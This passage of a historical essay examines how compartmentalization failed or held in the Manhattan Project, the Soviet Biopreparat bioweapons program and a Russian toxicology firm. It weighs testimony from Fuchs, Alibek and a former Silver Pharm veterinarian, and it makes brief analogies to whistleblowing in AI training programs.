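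Some of his ignorance came from a lack of interest rather than from secrecy. On a short visit to Montreal during this period, he learned that British and Canadian teams were designing a small reactor. He assumed it was meant for generating power in the distant future and took no great interest. A physicist of his ability might have asked what else the reactor would produce, but his own work gave him no reason to, and his Soviet contacts apparently didn't prompt him.

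### Los Alamos and the weekly colloquium

Hans Bethe, who headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, personally asked for Peierls. Peierls agreed on condition that he could bring two of his best collaborators, Fuchs and Tony Skyrme. Fuchs was due at Los Alamos around August 14, 1944, again with a letter confirming his British clearance.

The laboratory needed them because plutonium proved harder to use than uranium-235. Some of its atoms split spontaneously, and the neutrons they release would start the chain reaction too early if one piece of plutonium were fired into another. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around the plutonium squeeze it inward quickly and evenly. To predict whether this would work, theorists had to calculate how the explosive burned, how the metal moved under enormous pressure and how fast neutrons multiplied inside it. A theorist who had only one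 of these results could not finish the calculation.

Bethe considered Fuchs "one of the most valuable men in my division", according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*. Ralph Carlisle Smith, a security official at the laboratory, told the Atomic Energy Commission that Fuchs and Peierls made up two-thirds of the team whose work on the motion of compressed material made implosion possible. Oppenheimer remembered a paper by Fuchs that made the project's leaders realize they had been approaching a problem from the wrong angle. Fuchs probably could not have noticed that without knowing what the leaders were doing.

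The rules at Los Alamos made such contributions easier. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer had settled the policy by June 1943: a person could read a document if it would help him work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This was looser than need-to-know, since information can be helpful without being necessary. A group leader could give someone access to particular information, and a division leader could give a cleared person general access by recommending it in writing. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke.

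Oppenheimer also set up a technical colloquium, which soon met weekly and let scientists hear about work outside their own groups. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting the scientific staff and excluding technicians and others. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

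The compromise sorted people by rank, which was a poor guide to loyalty. It shut out machinists who might have been trustworthy and let in any cleared scientist. It was still practical, because a scientist was more likely than a machinist to have the missing idea. At the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance, Groves was still ambivalent. He praised Oppenheimer's work but testified that Oppenheimer "did not always keep the faith" on strict security rules, and that other leading scientists had not either, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

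### What Bethe told the FBI

Bethe told the FBI that Fuchs was in as vital a position as anyone on the project and could enter every part of the laboratory at any time. He said Fuchs could see the laboratory's information, except perhaps some top secret documents, and could get permission to read those if his work required it. Bethe added that Fuchs never tried to draw confidential information out of his colleagues. Fuchs "knew as much restricted information as anyone" and did not have to ask many questions to find out what was going on.

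Written records support Bethe. According to a Los Alamos memorandum of March 1945, British personnel had "full access to all documents and data" at the site. A later review by the Atomic Energy Commission found that the laboratory had a policy of giving the British group access to all its information, including the document room and organized meetings. George Placzek, another physicist there, told the FBI that Fuchs would not have needed to steal papers, because he could have written out the formulas from memory.

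In February 1945 Fuchs visited his sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and soon afterward he gave Gold a report of several pages in Boston. It summarized the whole problem of making a bomb as he then understood it, including the difficulty with plutonium and the case for implosion. In June he met Gold in Santa Fe and gave him a much fuller report on the plutonium bomb, including a sketch with dimensions. He had written it at Los Alamos, where he could check his figures against the files. He also told Gold the date and approximate site of the first test. Fuchs had not known why plutonium mattered when he was in New York, but within about ten months of arriving at Los Alamos he could describe a plutonium bomb in detail.

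Compartmentalization still limited what Fuchs could learn about Hanford. The Commission's review found that the British group could have learned about the chemistry there only by inference, and had seen only some of the engineering details of the reactors. The scientists who assessed the damage in 1950 called what Fuchs had passed on about projects like Hanford relatively minor. The ban on discussing production schedules was less effective. In September 1945 Fuchs gave Gold estimates of how much uranium-235 and plutonium the United States was making each month. Anyone who also knew how much a bomb required could have used these estimates to work out the approximate size of the American arsenal.

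### Harwell and the American secrets he could no longer reach

Fuchs left the United States in June 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research center. He resumed contact with Soviet intelligence around the end of the year, and from 1947 he dealt mainly with Alexander Feklisov, an officer based in London. He told the Soviets why Britain had chosen air-cooled reactors and how much plutonium its planned reactors at Windscale should produce. He added mathematical details about the plutonium bomb and wrote a note on the hydrogen bomb based on lectures he had heard at Los Alamos.

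Fuchs told Perrin that he had growing doubts in these years and did not pass on everything he knew. But in 1948 his contact asked whether he could get a report on "mixing devices". Fuchs had not seen the report, but he found it at Harwell and supplied extracts. In this case he was searching at a Soviet officer's request, not following his own research. As a senior scientist at Harwell, he could look up the report without having to get around any barrier.

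American secrets were now much harder for Fuchs to reach. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. When Fuchs visited Bethe in 1947, and when Bethe came to Harwell in 1948, Bethe was under orders not to discuss restricted matters, and he recalled the conversations as one-sided. In November 1947, Fuchs visited the Argonne laboratory near Chicago for an hour and ten minutes. He was escorted throughout and saw two instruments that a physics journal had already described. When Soviet contacts asked about the American stock of bombs, he could only repeat what he had known when he left Los Alamos.

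That barrier kept new information from Fuchs because he no longer had a job on the American side of it. But his expertise still brought him into discussions of the old secrets. He had come to the United States as one of five British delegates to a conference at which the Americans, British and Canadians discussed which wartime information they could declassify. Only people who already knew the secrets could judge which ones were safe to publish, and Fuchs, a Soviet agent, was one of them. Frederic de Hoffmann, a physicist at Los Alamos, told the FBI that he and others there had specifically asked for Fuchs because he knew the work so well. The Commission maintained that the delegates received no restricted information that was new to them.

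### Which jobs crossed the compartments

At least three other people spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos during the war, and their jobs gave them very different views of the bomb. *The fourth atomic spy*, a short article by two historians at the laboratory (Carr and McGehee, 2021), describes one of them, Oscar Seborer, whose spying other historians confirmed only in 2019. Seborer, a soldier trained in electrical engineering, joined a group working on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. In the spring of 1945 his superiors lent him to another division to prepare for the first test, took him back, and then lent him out again because the test director found him "extremely valuable".

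Seborer therefore moved across several parts of the project and probably knew a good deal about the firing circuit, something about the measuring equipment, and perhaps the general idea of implosion. Carr and McGehee still judge that he had only a limited view of the whole and knew far less than Fuchs, who they say knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. Seborer used the same skill in each place, while Fuchs needed other people's results to produce his own. Moving between compartments helps a worker combine knowledge from them, but only work that depends on other people's results, as Fuchs's did, actually brings that knowledge together.

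David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos and the brother of Ethel Rosenberg. According to court records cited in *Spies*, an older history page from the laboratory, he gave the Rosenbergs sketches of some of the plutonium bomb's components. A machinist has to know the exact shape of the part he is making, so Greenglass could draw a useful sketch without anyone explaining the rest of the bomb to him. Soviet physicists who already had Fuchs's reports could fit such a sketch into the design, but it would have been much harder to interpret without them.

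Sources disagree about how important Theodore Hall was as a spy. He had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he worked mainly on instruments for experiments that tested how evenly an implosion squeezed its core. *Spies* calls him probably a fairly low-level source, but says very little was known about what he had given away. The Department of Energy considers his information on implosion an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it. The department's view is more convincing, because someone who measures whether a device works has to know what it is supposed to do, whatever his rank. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so the Soviets could also use each man's reports as an independent check on the other's.

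George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family, studied chemistry in Moscow, and returned to the United States as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him without knowing this and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944, where he monitored radiation. He later did similar work in Dayton, Ohio, at a plant that made polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. A radiation monitor has to visit the places where people handle dangerous material, and has to know what the material is and roughly how much there is, so it would have made little sense to confine Koval to one building.

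Koval's training mattered as much as his access. Patricia Hansard, the Y-12 operator, also had badges for several buildings but could not tell what the plant made. Koval could interpret his readings, and he already had the backing of Soviet intelligence when he arrived. What he sent to Moscow is less well documented than what Fuchs sent, so his case is better evidence of what a safety job let someone see than of how much the Soviets gained.

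These jobs crossed compartments for practical reasons. Fuchs needed many inputs for one calculation, Hall had to compare a result with its intended function, and Koval had to track a hazard wherever it went. Managers could have split some of this work further, but then errors like the unsafe handling of uranium that led to Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge would have been harder to find.

A woman at the British office in New York typed scientific reports for Fuchs and Peierls, so she must have typed some of the secrets. When FBI agents interviewed her in 1950, she described Fuchs as quiet, studious and absent-minded, and had no useful information about his contacts. She could have given a spy a copy of a report, but she didn't need to understand the plant it described in order to type it.

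### Decrypted cables and a confession

Compartmentalization can expose a spy who asks for documents outside his task or turns up where he has no business, but Fuchs rarely had to do either. The FBI interviewed many of his former colleagues, and those who had known him well at Los Alamos said they had never suspected him. Feynman thought that Fuchs would probably have called him his closest friend there. The two had talked almost every night about subjects such as politics and security at the laboratory, but Feynman could not remember any of Fuchs's opinions. Deutsch recalled that scientists often debated whether someone should tell the Russians about the bomb, and that Fuchs was the only person he knew of who never joined in.

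The first real evidence came from intercepted Soviet cables, which American code breakers had begun working on during the war in a project later known as Venona. By August 1949 they had learned that a Soviet agent had obtained a secret report from the British team in New York in 1944. The Atomic Energy Commission found the report in its files. It was the third part of a study of how fluctuations affect a diffusion plant, and its author was K. Fuchs.

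Fuchs's authorship alone did not prove that he was the agent, since other people had read the report. The FBI initially considered four members of the team, Fuchs, Peierls, Kearton and Skyrme, and compared what it knew about each with the details in the messages. On September 22 it gave Fuchs's name to the British. Compartmentalization helped the investigators because few people had free access to the team's papers. Once they knew which paper had leaked, they had a short list of suspects.

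The decrypts were too secret to use in court, so the case depended on a confession. The FBI told even Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, only that the source was confidential and reliable. William Skardon of MI5, the British security service, questioned Fuchs on December 21, 1949, and Fuchs denied everything. He confessed in January, during what the National Park Service counts as the fourth interrogation. The police arrested him in early February, and a court sentenced him in March to fourteen years in prison, of which he served nine.

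### Did the compartments fail?

Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Fuchs's leak was "by far the most grave" of those known, according to Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript of the hearing. Some experts cited by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History estimate that Fuchs brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. Fuchs himself guessed at one point that he had saved the Soviets several years, and at another, at least one. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought the most useful thing Fuchs could have told the Soviets was which lines of research to ignore. Only someone with a broad view of the project could have told them that.

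One could conclude that the compartments failed. Groves had divided the project so that no single spy could give away the bomb, and Fuchs very nearly did. Even in New York, where the formal limits were tighter, he and his colleagues learned most of the design of a huge plant. At Los Alamos he learned production figures despite an explicit ban on discussing schedules. A defender of Groves could argue that the laboratory shared too much. It opened its documents to the British as a group, without asking which documents a particular theorist needed.

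The sequence of events suggests instead that managers relaxed the compartments where they thought the work required it. Fuchs learned about plutonium when Bethe's division needed him for implosion, and he stopped learning new American secrets when he left. In between, he learned relatively little about Hanford, which he did not work on. His knowledge followed his assignments quite closely, as would be expected if the barriers around them were working.

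Stricter rules at Los Alamos would have kept some things from Fuchs, perhaps including the production figures and the early discussions of the hydrogen bomb. But to hide the basic design of the plutonium bomb from him, the laboratory would have had to give up his help with it. Bethe thought the bomb would have taken longer without the British scientists. Groves, who had orders to finish it as early as possible, would have had to accept a delay to guard against a spy whose existence he did not suspect. The most important failure was in the vetting, though the loose access made the damage worse.

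Fuchs's case shows how much a job can reveal, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary employee would do with the knowledge. He knew the purpose of the project from 1941 and was not trying to find out whether his employers were breaking a rule. He also had Soviet contacts to report to. He estimated that he met them only about a dozen times in seven years, but they sometimes brought questions that helped him see what was worth finding, and they took his papers to physicists who could interpret them. An employee who comes across a broken rule in a secret program, whether it builds bombs or trains AI systems, usually has to recognize it without such prompting and then find a person who will listen.

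## Soviet and Russian weapons research behind civilian fronts

From 1973 the Soviet Union developed many of its biological weapons in institutes that passed for civilian. Many of these institutes belonged to Biopreparat, officially a state agency for producing medicines. The American wartime plants had broken no treaty, but the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents for offensive use but permits work on vaccines and other protection. Whether a laboratory was breaking the convention therefore depended largely on the purpose of its work, which is often the hardest thing for a worker to see.

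The main witness is Kanatjan Alibekov, a physician and army colonel who was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992. He then fled to the United States and became known as Ken Alibek. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), follows his career from trainee to manager and so describes several levels of the program as he saw them at different times.

### A civilian agency under a general

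In 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, issued a secret decree to expand the program, and the government founded Biopreparat the same year. Over the next decade officials opened dozens of weapons installations disguised as medical or pharmaceutical research centers, and drew in existing institutes of the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences. The new installations had respectable, vague names. The one at Omutninsk, about six hundred miles east of Moscow, was a branch of the Institute of Applied Biochemistry, and one in Leningrad was the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations.

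Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, said in Frontline's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that some of the establishments did legitimate civilian work. In his view, the civilian guise made the program harder to spot than a set of army laboratories would have been. It also let staff tell inspectors that a suspicious room was used for commercial work and refuse to show it on grounds of commercial secrecy.

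Major General Yury Kalinin, also a deputy minister, headed this civilian agency. About 150 people worked at its headquarters, a mansion in Moscow, where officers posed as ordinary scientists. Alibek never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian employee. Omutninsk appeared in coded cables as a post office box, B-8389. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept the secret files on the headquarters' third floor, where only Kalinin, Alibek and security staff could go.

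When a KGB officer brought papers to Alibek, the officer waited for the secretary to leave before speaking. Alibek called it a "fiction" that the secretaries did not know what the agency did. He also suspected that his driver had drawn conclusions from overheard conversations, though the driver never hinted at it. An official list of people with access to the secret would have omitted the secretaries and the driver, so it would have been a poor guide to who knew.

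### How many people worked in the program

Alibek and Handelman write that the whole program employed more than sixty thousand people at its peak in the late 1980s, including some thirty thousand at Biopreparat. The rest worked for other institutions, including the Ministry of Defense, the ministries of health and agriculture, and the Academy of Sciences. If the total is right, the program employed about half as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, though it lasted much longer.

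Davis estimated more loosely that the civilian side alone involved some fifty establishments and tens of thousands of people over about twenty-five years. Alibek counted more than forty sites. The two estimates are compatible, but they may not measure the same thing, since Davis could have meant everyone who ever worked there. They also may not be independent, because Davis was still in British intelligence when Alibek told American officials what he knew, and Davis may have learned some of it from them.

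Nobody outside Russia can check either figure against personnel records. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, a study for the US National Defense University, notes that all the program's documents from the time remain classified. The military officers and officials who ran it have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

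Alibek's figure of sixty thousand covers everyone engaged in research, testing, production and equipment design, not just those who knew about the weapons. A designer of steel tanks might have worked for the program for years without learning what the tanks would hold. Alibek did not estimate how many people understood the program's purpose.

### Who knew what at Omutninsk

Alibek arrived at Omutninsk in the summer of 1975, aged twenty-five. More than ten thousand people lived and worked in the compound, which had some thirty weathered brick buildings, a school and a heating plant. A concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded the working area, but the guards at the front gate wore no uniforms. Alibek thought the place could have passed for any remote, self-contained factory settlement in the country.

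The compound's official products were pesticides and other agricultural chemicals. A plant there had been making pesticides from microbes since the 1960s, so the cover story was partly true. The army had expanded the plant so that it could switch to biological weapons in wartime, and Biopreparat was adding new buildings and using the site to train its next generation of weapons scientists.

The people of nearby Omutninsk seemed uninterested in all this. The town had made weapons since Peter the Great built an iron foundry there, and most residents worked at a metal plant that supplied parts for rifles and artillery, so a fence was not unusual to them. Prisoners serving ten years or more put up the new buildings under a secret contract with the Ministry of Internal Affairs. Like the construction workers at Hanford, the prisoners saw walls and foundations before anyone used the rooms.

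Workers in the pesticide plant spent their days beside the trainees but, by Alibek's account, knew nothing of the training's real purpose. They regarded the newcomers as "fancy" graduates who had never done manual work, and made them scrub floors and wash machines before letting them help run the plant. The trainees then learned to grow harmless microbes in huge vats, move them between buildings through overhead pipes and keep them pure. Both groups did the same work with the same equipment, but the trainees were preparing to grow microbes that cause disease.

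In April 1975 a man in civilian clothes came to Alibek's medical institute in Siberia to interview students who specialized in infectious diseases. In a conversation of less than ten minutes, he told Alibek that he worked for an organization attached to the Council of Ministers, the highest body of the Soviet government, and that the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed that the man was not telling the whole truth, but was too flattered to care. Some of his classmates guessed that the recruits were going to biological research facilities, and one friend cheerfully told him that nobody lasted long in those programs.

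At Omutninsk a KGB officer interviewed each recruit alone. The forms described the work as top-secret research for defensive purposes. The officer told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning the making of biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek replied that he believed it too. The officer wished him luck and ended the interview after five minutes. Alibek wrote that no official raised a question of ethics with him again.

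These stories served different purposes. The pesticide story hid what the program made, but it would not have fooled anyone who had to handle dangerous bacteria. The defense story let trainees know they were working with diseases but misstated the purpose. The claim that the Americans were cheating hid very little, but it gave recruits who had guessed the purpose a reason to accept it. The officer had also told Alibek which rule the program was breaking, so Alibek knew enough to report the violation but had been given a reason not to.

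The trainees did discuss their work over drinks in the town's only restaurant. Some were proud to take part in secret affairs of state, and others were repelled by the idea of turning diseases into weapons. Vladimir Rumyantsev, a fellow doctor from the same institute, asked Alibek how physicians could do such work. After about four months, Alibek tried to leave. He traveled five hours by train to mail a vaguely worded letter to his father, a decorated veteran, asking him to request his son's transfer in a letter to the minister of defense. The minister replied warmly but refused. Alibek's doubts gave way to pride that such an important man thought him irreplaceable, and nobody in his group left.

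The layout of the buildings reinforced the secrecy. When Alibek returned to Omutninsk around 1980, he worked in Building 107, a new pilot plant with three nested zones. The outer zone held offices and laboratories for harmless organisms, with sunlit corridors and Communist Party banners. He wrote that a person could spend a whole day there without knowing what was happening deeper inside. A nurse stationed between the outer zone and the dangerous ones took each worker's temperature and checked his skin and gums for cuts, because any sign of bleeding barred him from entering. She must have known that the microbes inside could infect people, but a vaccine factory would need similar precautions, so she could not tell from her work alone that they were meant for weapons.

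### Why growing microbes gave so little away

According to Alibek, bacteria grow the same way whether they are used to make a pesticide, a vaccine or a weapon. In every case, a technician at a fermenter, the tank in which the bacteria multiply, has to keep the conditions steady and the contents pure. She can tell from her instruments whether the batch is healthy, but not who it is for.

The equipment also revealed little about the purpose of the work. In 1976 Biopreparat sent Alibek and Rumyantsev to Berdsk, in Siberia, where they built a microbiology laboratory from the contents of hundreds of unopened boxes. The boxes held fermenters from the United States and Japan, reactors from Czechoslovakia and flasks from France. Alibek later saw this as a vivid example of how his tools could serve civilian or military purposes. The manufacturers had presumably sold ordinary equipment to what looked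 like an ordinary laboratory.

As with the centrifuge rotor, a trained worker may recognize the product without knowing its purpose. A microbiologist can identify a dangerous bacterium, but people also need that bacterium to make vaccines, test treatments, or prepare a defense against an enemy who might use it. She could know the organism better than anyone else in the building and still believe she was protecting her country from it.

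In Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek used the term "dark zone" for research whose results could serve either defense or offense. He said that scientists who look at one another's work in such an area cannot tell its real purpose. He gave the example of experiments on a virus used in vaccines, whose results might also apply to a far more dangerous relative. A reader of the published paper would see only the vaccine virus. Some exercises for training AI models are similarly ambiguous, since a simulated office could be used to train either a tool or an autonomous agent.

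The program's purpose was clearer to the people who turned microbes into weapons and tested them. Every April a team of up to 150 scientists, technicians and soldiers left for an island in the Aral Sea, where they spent four or five months testing that year's weapons. The scientists could not tell their families where they were going or why. Soldiers fired the weapons and tied down the animals, so a conscript who knew no biology could see evidence of the program's purpose that a fermentation specialist in Omutninsk could not. Even he might have believed the work was defensive, because the army also tested protective equipment on the island, according to Zilinskas.

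The scale of the Soviet work was another clue. Davis conceded that a scientist anywhere might study one of these organisms out of curiosity, but he thought the Soviet work was too broad and used too many resources for curiosity to explain it. Most employees could not make that argument because they saw only one building, and it required a view of many institutes.

### What the managers did not know

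Zilinskas found that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the main decisions were made. Members of the Communist Party's leading bodies, the Politburo and the Central Committee, made those decisions with the military's General Staff. They chose to build a new program and ordered the Ministry of Defense to work out how to use the weapons in war.

Biopreparat's scientists still learned a good deal from military scientists, who, according to Zilinskas, told them things while they were working together "or in relaxed situations". He and a coauthor had based an earlier history of the program largely on interviews with former employees, scientists' autobiographies and articles by Russian reporters, so much of what outsiders know about the decisions originally came from what colleagues told each other.

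According to Alibek, army headquarters called him to a soundproof room in the winter of 1988 to meet three colonels from the unit that armed bombers and missiles with biological weapons. He had never met anyone from that unit. Lieutenant General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the army's side of the program, told him that someone "at the highest levels" had decided to put disease agents on a type of long-range missile, and asked him to help estimate how long preparing the missiles would take. The colonels knew about missiles but little about microbes, and the reverse was true of Alibek, so the meeting briefly connected two parts of the program that were normally kept separate.

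The colonels did not tell Alibek which cities were the targets, and he did not ask, though some names came up at later meetings. When the group took a smoking break in the hallway, the colonels complained about pressure from their superiors. Alibek never saw the colonels again, but he wrote that a person could learn more in such moments than from a month of memos.

Alibek knew the origins of his own agency only at second hand, because he was still a student at the time. By his account, the biologist Yury Ovchinnikov proposed the new program to the Ministry of Defense in 1972 and won over Brezhnev with private lectures on genetics. Zilinskas dates the decision to establish it to between 1969 and 1971. The officials who took part have never published their version.

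The most important thing Alibek did not know was that the American offensive program had ended. President Nixon stopped it in November 1969, but Alibek believed until December 1991 that it continued in secret. He and his colleagues thought of Biopreparat as their Manhattan Project, which was necessary because the enemy was doing the same. Then he visited the old American facilities with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned. Soviet intelligence knew of no others. He said a general warned his subordinates in the delegation that they would be dismissed if they failed to find evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none, left the army in January 1992 and gave up his other posts in February.

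If this is true, the program's second-ranking manager knew the task, the product and its intended use, but he believed a false justification for that use, and no document in his safe could have corrected him.

### What changed when Vladimir Pasechnik defected

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in the autumn of 1989. British intelligence had already concluded that the Soviet Union had a large offensive program. Davis said his staff knew the outline of the program but few details, especially about the weapons themselves. Academics had been skeptical, and governments wanted to be very sure before they accused a superpower of breaking a treaty.

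Pasechnik gave the analysts information they could not work out from outside. Some of them had been debating whether the program was tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, for crippling an enemy's homeland. Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read one of the first messages about Pasechnik, because it showed that a large part of the program was strategic. Over the following months, Pasechnik's questioners pieced together a description of a secret network that had operated throughout the Soviet Union continuously since the early 1970s.

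Davis did not explain how Pasechnik came to understand his own institute. The institute developed methods and equipment for growing disease agents, so its director would have had to know what other sites needed and whether the results worked for them. He probably did not have to work out the purpose from clues, as a junior scientist would have. His evidence shows how much a director could reveal, but little about what his laboratory staff knew.

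In April 1990 the British and American ambassadors presented the accusation at the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. In January 1991 a joint team spent two weeks visiting four sites, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Alibek told Frontline that the pressure that began in 1989 forced Biopreparat to open its facilities and started the dismantling of the program.

He also said that from about 1986 the government had been asking whether Biopreparat could open some of its sites without revealing their purpose. Many scientists and managers thought this was impossible because the facilities were clearly offensive. Their reaction suggests they knew the defensive story was false, since people who believed it would have had much less reason to worry about visitors.

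During the visits, prepared staff were able to obstruct even expert inspectors. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis wanted to look inside a six-sided steel chamber and asked for the light. His hosts said the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a small flashlight, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go until an interpreter reminded him that the team was on an official mission. Inside, the steel door was badly dented. Davis took the dents as a sign of explosive tests, but his hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

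At Vector, a virus institute near Novosibirsk, a question about smallpox stopped the tour for about an hour. Davis supposed that the hosts were telephoning for instructions. Alibek, who was part of the management, later said he had repeatedly asked the minister of health to move Moscow's legally held stock of smallpox virus to Vector. One of his main reasons was that an official reason to have the virus there would give Vector a cover story for the work it was already doing.

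The inspectors therefore left without a confession. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive program, and Alibek gave American officials a much fuller account after he arrived that year. According to Zilinskas, later Russian officials went back to describing the program as purely defensive.

### How far to believe the people who were there

Former weapons scientists have good reasons to play down what they knew. Davis noticed in 1991 that his hosts seemed afraid he would take home information that implicated them personally under international law. He thought many of them had probably never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention. That may be true of some, but anyone who had heard the KGB speech that Alibek describes would have had a strong motive to pretend not to know about it.

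Alibek wrote in his memoir that he had seen through the recruiter's defensive story. He also wrote that after the meeting about missiles, he did not remember giving a moment's thought to having planned the deaths of millions. These admissions reflect badly on him, so he had little reason to invent them.

His belief in an American program is harder to assess because it makes his conduct easier to excuse, as do his failed attempt to leave Omutninsk and his shock at the 1991 visit. But the belief was plausible for a Soviet officer who had heard the same thing since school. His resignation within weeks of the visit is consistent with it, though the Soviet Union was also collapsing that month and many officers were reconsidering their careers.

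The figure of sixty thousand deserves some caution, because he may have been more tempted to exaggerate the program than to understate it. By the time of his interview, he was urging the United States to fund a new kind of medical defense against biological weapons, and a larger Soviet program would have strengthened his case.

Alibek's account of the pesticide workers has another weakness. He was reporting what they did not know while under orders not to discuss the subject with them. A worker who wondered why army doctors were learning to run fermenters would have been unwise to say so to one of the doctors. Alibek saw that the workers treated his group as spoiled graduates, but he could not tell whether any of them had guessed why the group was there.

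### A veterinarian at Silver Pharm

In May 2026 the Russian investigative outlet The Insider published an interview with Nadezhda Zavyalova, a veterinarian who worked for the St. Petersburg company IFK Silver Pharm from 2012 to 2014. The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes* alleges that Russia used the company as a cover for testing chemical weapons, including Novichok, a group of nerve agents. Attackers used one of these agents to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and a different one to poison the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020.

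Zavyalova had left veterinary clinics because the pay was low. Her husband found an advertisement for a secretary on a classified-ads site, but when the company learned of her training, it hired her as a junior research associate instead. The man who interviewed her after hours at 4 Lesoparkovaya Street belonged, as she understood it, to the Kirov Military Medical Academy and not to the company. He barely looked at her diplomas. The company told her it was developing antidotes for victims of chemical attacks.

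Despite its name, the company manufactured no medicines. Almost every day she and her colleagues exposed rats to a toxic substance, treated some of them and recorded what happened. Many of the rats had seizures or began to suffocate. She prepared the treatments but never the poisons, and often did not know which poison the rats had received. She remembered chlorine, phosgene, ammonia and the choking agent chloropicrin. She believed that a senior colleague worked with soman, a nerve agent, and had heard that others handled sarin.

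She saw many signs of the military. Several officers from the academy had their own office at the company. Some would leave with briefcases the staff jokingly called "classified", and new substances would appear when they returned. They asked her to translate English papers about acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block. Everyone entered the compound through one checkpoint. When she asked a colleague what was in the main building, an officer walking behind them said, "You don't need to know that."

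Zavyalova got a more direct clue in a few of the experiments, when a colleague let slip what result the client expected. Sometimes the client expected the treated animals to die, and she said the point of those experiments was for the antidote to fail. The staff also falsified results to keep clients happy, for instance by reviving rats that were supposed to survive a swimming test.

She did not conclude from any of this at the time that she was helping to develop weapons. She said she did not realize she was working at a military facility and mostly did not care what the substances were. She worried more about her own safety. The fume hoods worked badly, the room smelled of chlorine after experiments, and the staff had to bring their own lab coats. She earned 22,000 rubles a month, about $700, and resigned because the pay was not worth the risk to her health.

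After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, she and her husband emigrated. When she needed information about her old jobs, he searched for the company online and found that it had closed in 2025 and that a court case involved two of her former superiors. NV's *Військові йшли з валізками*, a Ukrainian news report on the interview, describes the case as large-scale fraud. The couple then discovered that Silver Pharm shared an address with a Defense Ministry institute for military medicine, which she called a shock. She thinks the other junior associates knew as little as she did, but is sure the senior ones knew more.

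Her claim that she did not recognize the facility as military is hard to reconcile with the presence of officers in the next office. She may have meant that she knew of military customers but thought the premises belonged to a company, which would be a smaller mistake. She also has a reason to describe it this way, since she now lives abroad and is talking about experiments that may have helped poisoners. Still, she volunteered that she had falsified data and had not cared what was in the syringes. The antidote story also explained most of what she saw, since armies have a legitimate need for antidotes and testing them requires administering poison.

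Even the failures have more than one explanation, since a client might want proof that an old antidote does not work in order to sell a new one. Alexander Polupan, a physician who helped treat Navalny, commented on her account for The Insider. He thought that the seizures and fluid in the lungs fitted nerve agents in general, including Novichok, and that the researchers might have been looking for poisons that resist standard treatment. But even with hindsight and far more relevant training than she had, he said it was not entirely clear whether they wanted to kill the animals or find ways to save them.

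### What other evidence supports her account

The Insider published Zavyalova's employment record and a company profile that lists the military medicine institute and the academy among Silver Pharm's government clients. These documents are evidence that she worked at Silver Pharm, as she claims, and that the company had ties to the military, but they do not show which poisons it tested.

The British government has since sanctioned the institute. The FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), issued on July 6, lists its address as 4 Lesoparkovaya Street, the same one Zavyalova gave. The notice cites "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the institute has engaged in, supported or promoted prohibited chemical weapons activity. It also names the institute's head, Sergei Chepur, whom Zavyalova thinks she recognized from photographs as one of her supervisor's visitors. It does not mention Silver Pharm.

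That wording sets a legal standard well below proof. The UK government's press release of the same day, *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*, is more categorical and counts the institute among those involved in developing and making toxic chemicals. It mentions research by three other people on the list, but gives no specific evidence about Chepur.

Earlier allegations against the institute came from a 2020 investigation led by Bellingcat, a group that works largely from open sources and leaked data. According to the German broadcaster DW, the investigators claimed the institute had led research on Novichok and its use as a weapon since 2010. Business Insider reported their finding that Chepur had been in phone contact at least 65 times with members of a Russian military intelligence unit in the months before the attack on Skripal. Chepur accused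 Bellingcat of lying. The Insider was a partner in that investigation, according to *Russia’s Clandestine Chemical Weapons Programme*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, so the 2020 and 2026 allegations do not come from independent sources.

The dates also weaken the shared address as evidence for 2012 to 2014. NV, citing The Insider, reports that the institute was registered at Lesoparkovaya Street in 2015, and Zavyalova had left by then. The institute could have occupied the building before registering there, and the officers and the guarded compound point to a military site in her time as well.

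The evidence that Silver Pharm did toxicology for the Russian military is fairly good. The evidence that Zavyalova's group tested Novichok is much weaker, and she did not claim to have seen it. Staff kept their data on company flash drives that they were allowed to take home, and she still had one after she resigned in 2014. It could have helped to settle the question, but she had no idea that an inspector might want it and eventually threw it away.

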